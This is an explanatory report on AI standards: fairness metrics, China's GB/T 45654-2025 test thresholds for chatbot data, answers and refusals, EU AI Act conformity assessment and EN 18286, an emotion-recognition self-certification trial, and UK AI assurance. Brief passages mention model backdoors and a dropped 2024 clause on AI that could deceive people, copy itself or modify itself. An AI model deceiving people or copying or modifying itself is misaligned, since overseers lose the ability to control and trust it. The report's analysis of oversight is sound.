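The company cannot satisfy everybody by making every measure equal. The groups contain 400 qualified men and 320 qualified women, so if the company shortlisted 300 people from each group, equal recall would require five qualified men for every four qualified women. The women's shortlist would then have lower precision than the men's. More engineering can reduce the number of mistakes, but it cannot make both recall and precision equal as long as the groups differ in this way and each shortlist has 300 places.

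So somebody has to decide which inequality matters most, because the formulas can't settle that. Someone who thinks past discrimination has distorted judgments of who is qualified has good reason to look at selection rates, while someone who trusts those judgments will prefer recall. An employer worried about wasted interviews may look only at precision.

A standard could still make it harder for a company to choose the metric that makes its product look best. It could require the company to name its metric and explain the choice before testing, then publish selection rate, recall and precision for each group whatever the results. Customers and applicants could then see the inequalities, including those the company had decided to accept.

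## What tests must a generative AI service pass under China's safety standard?

GB/T 45654-2025, China's standard for generative AI services, sets pass marks for a model's training data and answers, whereas GB/T 45288.2, the testing standard for large models, does not define a pass. The generative AI standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English in May 2026.

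The standard mainly applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary public chatbots. Suppose a start-up wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot that answers questions in Chinese and English and draws pictures.

### Training data

Before the start-up collects data from a source, which can be a domain name, a supplier or an open-source dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It must check again after collecting, and may not train on the data if the share is above 5 per cent. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subversion and breaches of privacy.

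The start-up then has to filter all the data it has kept. An assessor checks the records and the result:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on sources, before and after collection | 10% of the records at each stage | No source above 5% collected or used |
| Open-source datasets | 10% of datasets | All licensed or authorised |
| Data the provider collected itself | 1,000 items, then 100 | Collection records for all 1,000; nothing among the 100 that others had barred from collection |
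| Purchased data | 10% of transaction records | Contract, supplier's commitments and provider's review for all |
| Users' input | 10%, or 1,000 items | Users' authorisation for all |
| Content, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Content, checked by keywords or classifiers | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Data known to contain personal information | 1,000 items, or 10% | Consent or another legal basis for all |
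| Data known to contain sensitive personal information | 1,000 items, or 10% | Separate consent or another legal basis for all |
| All training data, for personal information | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis wherever it appears |
| All training data, for sensitive personal information | 4,000 items | Separate consent or another legal basis wherever it appears |

Because the chatbot handles text and pictures, people have to check the content of 4,000 text items and 4,000 pictures. The pass mark is 96 per cent, so up to 160 of each may be unacceptable. A set of a billion documents that only just met this mark would contain 40 million unacceptable ones. The mark for automatic checks is higher. The standard gives no reason, but it may be because keywords and classifiers miss things that people notice.

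The rule on personal information is much stricter, since a single item without a legal basis fails the check. But a sample of 4,000 can easily miss rare problems. If one item in 10,000 contained personal information without a legal basis, the sample would miss all of them about 67 per cent of the time (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰). At that rate, a set of a billion documents would contain 100,000 such items.

A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), repeats the 5, 96 and 98 per cent marks. It requires people to check 4,000 items from all the training data together rather than 4,000 of each type, so a start-up that followed only this standard could do half as much checking. The assessor also checks 1,000 samples for each type of source to confirm that they carry a record of where they came from. The same agencies' draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety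 Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required only 100.

GB/T 45654 requires several sources for each language and each type of data, but doesn't specify how many. GB/T 45652 requires at least two, each supplying at least 1 per cent, so a company could take 99 per cent of its English text from one website and still comply. Read literally, this rule also forbids more than 100 sources, because 101 sources cannot each supply 1 per cent. Companies often collect text from many thousands of websites, so an assessor would presumably have to treat the whole collection as one source. Both standards also require companies that use foreign data to mix in a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, without giving a figure.

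### Annotation

Annotators label examples the model learns from. Functional annotation trains it to do a task, such as summarising a contract, and safety annotation trains it to avoid harmful answers. Annotators have to pass an assessment before they start, and they may not review their own work on a task. The assessor reads at least ten sets of task records to check this.

For functional annotation, a person must check a sample from every batch, but the standard sets no sample size or accuracy rate. Annotators redo a batch if its sample contains errors, and the company discards it if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content. For safety annotation, a reviewer must approve every item. This is expensive, but a wrong safety label could teach the chatbot to give the answers the company wants to prevent.

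### The model's answers

The start-up next builds a list of keywords and three banks of test questions, which must cover both of its languages and both text and pictures.

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each of 8 risks to "socialist core values"; 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that test content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks; 20 for each of 14 others | Monthly |
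| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | Monthly |

The assessor draws questions at random from these banks and applies four marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Content, judged by keywords or classifiers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
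| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The chatbot can therefore give up to 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass that test. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 dangerous questions, and it can refuse no more than 15 of the 300 harmless ones.

The limit on refusing harmless questions is important because a chatbot that refused everything would do very well on the content tests. The 13 subjects include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so the chatbot can't avoid politics. It should explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to write a call to overthrow it. The provider of a specialised model, such as one that only answers tax questions, may leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions to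 answer, but must then include them in the bank of questions to refuse.

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. Users of a service that barely passed would see fewer than one bad answer in ten, because most of them ask ordinary questions and the company can filter out some bad answers. But the tests on answers do not measure how well the filter works.

The binding main clauses, which use "shall", set the 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers. The 96 and 98 per cent marks for data and both refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". The main clause on refusals requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, with no tolerance for error. If that clause were read literally, one wrong refusal would breach it, so the appendix makes an impossible requirement testable by allowing some errors.

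The standard sets no pass mark for accuracy or usefulness, and only requires the company to take technical measures to improve them. The company must also audit its code for security flaws, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and reassess safety after important updates. The standard does not define "important", so a company that updates its model every week can largely decide for itself when to repeat the tests.

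### Safety measures

Most of the requirements for the service around the model are yes-or-no checks. The start-up has to disclose the chatbot's limitations, accept complaints and set deadlines for handling them, and employ enough people to monitor the service. If it trains on users' conversations, it has to let them opt out easily, for example within four clicks of the main screen. An assessor can count the clicks in a minute, but also has to confirm that the opt-out works.

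If children may use the chatbot, their guardians must be able to set limits, such as a maximum time for using it. The standard requires protection appropriate to the risk when the chatbot is used for medical information, psychological counselling, financial information or public security, but it sets no higher pass mark for these uses. A model that runs on a phone needs its own safety module, which reviews answers and keeps logs while the phone is offline.

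### Thirty-one risks and one pass rate

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
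| Other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy, misuse of personal information |
| Needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in fields such as medicine |

The first four groups closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. The list therefore combines concerns that most countries share, such as discrimination and personal data, with control of political speech. Both appear even within the first group, which includes promoting terrorism and harming the national image.

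All 31 risks count equally towards the 90 per cent mark, but they do not get equal numbers of questions. The minimum coverage accounts for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. If it uses all 870 for the first group, socialist core values, a random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 635 on that group, 225 on discrimination and 10 each on privacy and personal information.

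Two chatbots could get the same result on such a test in very different ways:

| Bad answers in 1,000 | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the state | 80 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 5 | 60 |
| Privacy and personal information | 0 | 20 |
| Everything else | 5 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 91% | 91% |

Chatbot B violated privacy or misused personal information every time a question invited it to, and discriminated in more than a quarter of the answers that tested for discrimination. A European hospital would much prefer Chatbot A, whose main fault is that it readily criticises the Chinese government, though a Chinese regulator might well prefer Chatbot B. Neither could use the pass rate to tell the two chatbots apart.

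Reporting each risk separately would solve this but require far more questions. A chatbot that answered all 20 questions on a risk correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14 per cent for that risk.

### What a pass at 90 per cent shows

Suppose the 1,000 questions are random draws from a very large pool. The chance of passing one content test then depends on the share of the whole pool that the model would answer acceptably:

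| True rate | Chance of at least 900 good answers |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test usually rejects a model whose true rate of good answers is 88 per cent, but a model at exactly 90 per cent has about an even chance of passing. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was above 90 per cent, a regulator would have to require about 917 good answers out of 1,000, not 900.

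The standard does not limit repeated attempts, which weaken the test further. A model at 88 per cent that took ten separate tests would have about one chance in four of passing at least once. A company that reported only the passing result would make the model look better than it is.

The smaller refusal tests are less precise. A model that refuses 93 per cent of dangerous questions would still refuse at least 285 of 300 about one time in ten.

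A model can get a perfect score and still give many bad answers in use. If it gives no bad answers to 1,000 random questions, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If the rate in use were also 0.3 per cent, a service giving a million answers a day would produce about 3,000 bad ones.

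### Why the company's own questions weaken the result

If the start-up's bank contains the minimum of 2,000 questions, a test of 1,000 uses half of it, and a model that handles 88 per cent of the bank correctly would pass only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The test then measures performance on the bank more reliably than if the questions came from a very large pool, but it still doesn't measure performance on questions outside the bank.

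The company writes those questions. To test for regional discrimination, it could ask whether people from a certain province are dishonest, which almost any modern chatbot would handle well. A request for a comedy sketch about a landlord from that province would be a harder test. The same model might score 98 per cent on a bank of obvious questions and 80 per cent on subtle ones, and both banks could meet the standard's rules on size and coverage.

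The company can also train the model on its test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, and does not require the company to keep the final test questions separate. The model could learn to answer those 2,000 questions without becoming much safer on others. The company also writes the rules for judging answers and builds the keyword list and classifiers that mark answers automatically. If its classifier cannot recognise sarcasm, sarcastic insults will pass both the training data filter and the test of the model's answers.

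So the 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent figures apply only to questions like those in the bank. Measuring how the chatbot behaves in use would require drawing questions at random from those users ask. An outside tester with secret questions would reveal more about how it handles attacks than a random sample would.

### What changed from the 2024 document

The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that the cybersecurity committee released in February 2024. The main marks stayed the same, at 96 and 98 per cent for data, 90 per cent for answers, and 95 and 5 per cent for refusals. Much else changed:

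| Subject | February 2024 | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Data checked by people | 4,000 items in all | 4,000 of each type |
| Content tests | Three, by people, keywords and classifiers | Two, with keywords and classifiers combined |
| Another company's foundation model | Must be one filed with the regulator | No such clause |
| Chips and software | Company must assess the supply chain | No such clause |
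| Users who enter prohibited material | Company acts after three times in a row or five in a day | Company sets and announces its own limit |
| Safety annotation rules | Must cover all 31 risks | Should cover all 31 risks |
| Backdoors | No such clause | Regular checks |
| Models on phones and other devices | No such clause | Safety module and updates |

TC260 also dropped a requirement to give annotators enough time for each task. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), the draft of May 2024, still included both this requirement and the clause on chips. The time requirement matters because a reviewer with a few seconds for each item can approve everything without reading it.

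The 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. Removing this passage did not lower any pass mark, because it had no test attached. But the list of 31 risks does not mention these dangers by name. Instructions for making a chemical weapon would probably count as content prohibited by law, yet a company could fill that category with 50 questions on other subjects.

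### From the results to a filing

Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. It marked each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons. If the company used a safeguard other than the one specified, it had to prove that its safeguard worked equally well. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part.

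The final standard leaves out the rules on signatures and the overall report. It sets out how to judge each item and is meant for companies, outside assessors and regulators. Its introduction connects it to the state's procedures for filing and registration.

Those procedures are based on the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that only uses a model internally is exempt. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess the service's safety and file it with the CAC. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's city government, the CAC's provincial office passes the application to the national office. A service that only calls a model another company has already filed goes through a separate registration.

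Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes how filing worked in practice, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Companies submitted their self-assessment, annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions, and gave the authorities accounts to test the model before launch. If the authorities were dissatisfied, the company adjusted the model and tried again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers said that the CAC used outside agencies for the testing.

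These tests partly solve the problem of companies choosing their own questions, since a company does not control what the authorities ask. They also mean that scoring 90 per cent on its own test may not be enough. Scholars disagree about whether the process is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many firms only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan points out that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the repeated testing better, at least for public chatbots in 2024. The CAC does not publish unsuccessful applications, so outsiders cannot calculate how many services fail.

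The number of successful filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise reported 190 in August 2024, and China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported 346 by the end of March 2025. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each live service must display its model's name and its filing or registration number, so a user can at least check that the start-up has been through the procedure.

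### Enforcement

The regulator punishes companies that skip the assessment. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes ten of the CAC's recent enforcement cases, two of them about generative AI. A company in Sichuan offered a chatbot and image generator inside WeChat without labelling the output or carrying out the required assessment, and the authorities ordered it to take the program down. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models, also without an assessment. The authorities warned it and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. Neither case involved a company that took the tests and failed them.

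Reports differ on how hard the tests are in practice. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, when the written minimums were 2,000 and 500. 9to5Mac's account of a later Journal report gave figures of 2,000 questions and 95 per cent refusals, which match the standard. Woo reported in the Journal that specialised agencies now help companies pass. These agencies can make a model safer, but they can also teach a company which questions to expect.

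The authorities also act against content after launch. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that they removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, and that some officials were wary of regulating too much. Without the total amount of content, it is hard to judge from this figure how often filed services fail. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, a repost of a Journal article, mentions findings by researchers outside China that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. This is some evidence that the system does more than control political speech, but it does not separate the effect of the standard from that of other rules.

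CSET doubts that China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. This doubt seems weaker for the tests of answers. At a minute per answer, one person could judge the 1,600 answers in the manual tests in about 27 hours, which even a start-up could manage for every major update. But getting permission for all the personal information and copyrighted work in a huge collection of web pages would cost vastly more, and a company that didn't get it could often still pass a check of 4,000 items.

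## What does it mean, legally and commercially, to meet a standard?

A Chinese start-up that passes the tests in GB/T 45654 still has to file its chatbot with the regulator. In the European Union, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider can also pay a certification company for a certificate, which may impress customers but often has no legal effect.

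### How a standard comes to carry a presumption

Article 40 of the AI Act (reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) creates a presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, and only "to the extent that those standards cover" the Act's requirements.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). The committee JTC 21 then drafts the text. EU officials attend its meetings as "European Counsellors" but do not write the standards, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

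Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If the Commission finds that the standard accurately reflects the Act, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. A company that follows the standard before then may already comply with the Act, but it still has to prove that it does.

The provider applies the standard and keeps the evidence, but does not need a certificate to benefit from the presumption. Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on logging, and the company behind the CV-screening program follows it. If an authority asks whether the program's logs are good enough, the company can show that it followed the standard, and the authority then needs a reason to think the logs break the law anyway. Without the standard, the company would have to explain why its own way of keeping logs satisfies the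 Act.

The authority can challenge the company by showing that it did not follow the standard, for example because the program stopped recording events for a month. It can also show that the program breaks the law even though the company followed the standard, perhaps because the drafters did not foresee a certain kind of failure. If the standard is inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation.

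National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, will handle most of these cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for some systems, including most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, if OpenAI sold a CV-screening program based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise the same program if a small company built it on OpenAI's model.

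The AI Office can demand documents, inspect offices, appoint outside experts, and order a company to give access to its system and explain it. It has to send a company its preliminary findings before finding it in breach. It can then order changes and impose fines. If a company ignores an order, the AI Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of finding a breach.

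### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard to complete the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026).

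EN 18286 mainly concerns one article of the Act, Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the public sample of the October 2025 draft, includes the contents list, the definitions and the first of the main requirements. JTC 21 revised the text afterwards, so the final standard may differ. In the draft, quality means complying with the law, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, it includes meeting customers' expectations. If the CV program broke the Act, employers' satisfaction with it would not count towards its quality.

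The draft requires a provider to write a strategy for complying with the Act, and to maintain procedures for the system's whole life. For the CV company, some of these might look like this:

| Subject in the draft | What the CV company might do |
|---|---|
| Roles and authorities | Name a manager who can stop a release |
| Verification and validation | Check each version against written requirements before selling it |
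| Supply chain | Agree with the supplier of its language model on what information the supplier will provide |
| Changes | Decide whether an update needs a new conformity assessment |
| Post-market monitoring | Collect figures on rejected applicants from employers |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authority |
| Review | Check regularly that the procedures work |

A company does not need a separate quality system to comply with Article 17. A maker of medical devices, for example, can add the new requirements to the system it already runs under ISO 13485. The amended Act also requires the effort to be proportionate to the provider's size. Small and medium-sized companies may comply with some parts of the article in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked companies. Before the amendment, only microenterprises could do this.

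### What EN 18286 leaves uncovered

A company can follow EN 18286 fully and still not know whether its product meets the Act's requirements. The standard requires a procedure for verifying the CV program, but the requirements for the program itself are in a different part of the law. CEN's draft lists them as the "essential requirements": risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In October 2026, JTC 21 was still working on the standards for these subjects, including prEN 18228 on risk management.

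Even the presumption of conformity for quality management is awkwardly worded. For high-risk systems, Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity with Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17, which covers quality management, is in Section 3. The European Commission's request for the standards also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, the law gives no presumption for the main subject of EN 18286. The Commission cited the standard anyway, and a sentence that the 2026 regulation added to Article 40 refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. A court would probably accept the presumption, but a provider that relies on it should expect an opponent to bring up the wording.

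There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It points their developers to a code of practice instead. Developers can use the code to show that they comply, but it does not carry a presumption of conformity.

### What a provider does without a cited standard

The Act's requirements apply whether or not a standard exists. For each essential requirement, CEN's draft lets a provider choose one of these approaches or combine several:

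- a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal
- common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself
- another standard
- another technical specification or solution, including one the provider has developed

The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors, studies the risks of that use in depth, and develops its own technical solution. The CV company could do the same for accuracy. It might take its metrics from an international or even a Chinese standard, choose a pass mark, and explain in its technical documentation why an "appropriate" level of accuracy for recruitment means, say, a recall of at least 0.80.

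This gives the company freedom but little certainty. An authority might think 0.80 is too low, and the company would have no presumption to rely on.

Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system is deemed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and meets the relevant conditions in that law.

### When the rules for high-risk systems begin

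The missing standards are one reason why the EU postponed these rules. National authorities and assessment bodies were also late.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

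The CV program therefore has to comply from December 2027, while the X-ray program, as a medical device, has until August 2028.

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the regulation's introduction, a provider can rely on this exemption as long as it lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before that date. If the CV company sold its first copy on 1 December 2027, it could go on selling the same program to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launched a day later would have to comply at once. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

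This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if they know how to improve it. The advantage may be short-lived for AI companies, because most of them update their products often. That will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design, which the regulation does not specify.

### Three ways of showing conformity

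| | Provider's own assessment | Notified body | Commercial certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The provider | An outside body that a national authority has designated | A certification company |
| What they examine | Quality system, technical documentation and development process | Quality system and technical documentation | Whatever the chosen standard covers |
| Where it applies | Recruitment and most other Annex III uses | Some biometric systems and many regulated products | Wherever a provider or customer wants it |
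| Effect under the AI Act | The provider can declare conformity | The provider can declare conformity if the body approves | None by itself |

The CV company assesses itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets this procedure for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the Act, lists the steps. The company verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the program meets the essential requirements. It also verifies that the program's development and its monitoring after release match the documentation.

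No outsider has to see the results before the program goes on sale. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the company knows its own program best, but the assessors work for the business that wants to sell it. Under a harmonised standard, the company would still assess itself, but an authority could check its judgment more easily later by comparing the file with an agreed text.

For biometric systems, applying a standard can determine who does the assessment. Under Article 43(1), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications, can do the assessment itself or use a notified body. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of the standard, it must use a notified body. If the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body for the restricted part.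 So unless more standards or common specifications are in place before December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside assessment.

A similar rule covers products such as toys and lifts. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. If the product includes high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements, so applying EN 18286 alone is not enough.

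Providers can normally choose any notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. JTC 21 is drafting another standard, prEN 18285, to make the assessments consistent. According to VDE, a German association that tests and certifies electrical products, the standard covers the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

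There may not be enough notified bodies with the right skills. The 2026 regulation lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The regulation also introduces separate codes for text, images, generative AI and emerging technologies, the last of which includes AI agents. This should stop a body that knows only image recognition from approving AI agents.

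### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 certification belongs in the last column of the table. Like the X-ray company's certificate, it concerns an organisation's processes, whereas the Act's essential requirements apply to each high-risk system. If the CV company released a program for scoring video interviews a few months after its audit, the certificate might well cover the company's work on the program, even though the auditor never saw the program itself.

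The certificate also does not show that the company has a legally adequate quality system, since the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for Article 17 and asked for EN 18286 instead. A certified company can still reuse much of its work and concentrate on the gaps, because an annex to the draft of EN 18286 shows which of its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate for EN 18286 would come closer to the law, but it too would be about the organisation.

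### A trial of self-certification

A structured self-assessment can still uncover serious faults. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried one on software that recognises emotions from faces. The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam watches a visitor's face and the plot of a film changes with the visitor's emotions. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire about six aspects of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

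The assessors rebuilt the original software because nobody maintained it any more, then assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The software classifies emotions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The rebuilt version was right about 54 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as random guessing. But its average confidence in its answers was only 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely.

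A second measure, entropy, confirmed the problem. Entropy is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each emotion. With four emotions, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the software scored 1.38. The accuracy figure alone did not show this. The training data also lacked information about people's race, age and sex, so nobody could have tested the software for fairness.

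The researchers then built a larger model, added a third collection of photographs, and used another program to estimate the race, age and sex of the people shown.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not tested | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not tested | 7.9 points |
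| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not tested | 45.6% |

They concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, the two aspects they examined. The software clearly improved, partly because the catalogue's questions led them to look for these faults.

The pass itself is less convincing. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was more than 22 percentage points lower than for any younger group. The researchers acknowledged this gap but accepted it because they could not find more data and older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but a hospital that bought the software because it had "passed: fairness" could make serious mistakes about its older patients. Blurred pictures also reduced accuracy to 55 per cent, below the 60 per cent minimum for the overall test. The researchers accepted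 this too, because whoever installs the camera can prevent blur.

If 78.7 per cent is the average confidence over all answers, the improved model is overconfident, since it is right only 68.2 per cent of the time. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of photographs, so part of the 14-point improvement may be due to easier photographs.

The researchers ran out of time and left four of the six aspects untested, although some carried as much risk as the two they chose. They had also built the system they were judging, so an independent assessor might have disagreed about the older visitors. The trial could not establish whether the software complied with the AI Act because, as Autischer and colleagues point out, Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not one of the Act's assessment procedures. Emotion recognition is also a biometric use, so without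 a full set of standards or common specifications, a provider selling such a system under the new rules would need a notified body even if the system did well in the provider's own assessment.

### Buyers, insurers and assurance firms in Britain

Outside the EU's procedures, a buyer who wants an independent opinion has to hire someone to provide it. Britain has a growing market for this work, known as AI assurance. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 companies with about 12,500 employees. They contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the roadmap projected that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. A year earlier, the UK government had suggested a 2035 figure of more than £6.53 billion, so neither projection deserves much weight.

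The roadmap identifies four shortages:

- **Quality.** Buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence exist for people who do this work, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, issues them. DSIT also cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum that up to 38 per cent of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm.
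- **Skills.** An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the industry in question. Firms struggle to find such people and mostly train their own.
- **Information.** Companies are often reluctant to show outsiders their training data or models, because they fear for their trade secrets or their security.
- **Innovation.** AI changes quickly, and assurance firms have few places to develop new methods together with AI developers.

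The shortage of information seems the most serious for a buyer. An assessor who saw only the CV company's documents could confirm that it had a test plan. One who also had the program and the test data could rerun the tests and might find the career-gap problem. Both could truthfully call their work "independent assurance", so an employer should first ask what the assessor saw. One technical solution is a secure environment where an assessor can test a model but not copy it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

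DSIT considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with the professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Best practice is still changing, and a certificate for a method could suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certification can also be slow. DSIT notes that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, takes six months to a year on average, by which time an AI company may have replaced its model.

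This is a sensible order, but professional certification helps a buyer less than it may appear to, because a well-qualified assessor can still have too little time or access. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products, so under the plan the employer would have no mark to look for on the CV program. However, UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which would make those certificates more trustworthy.

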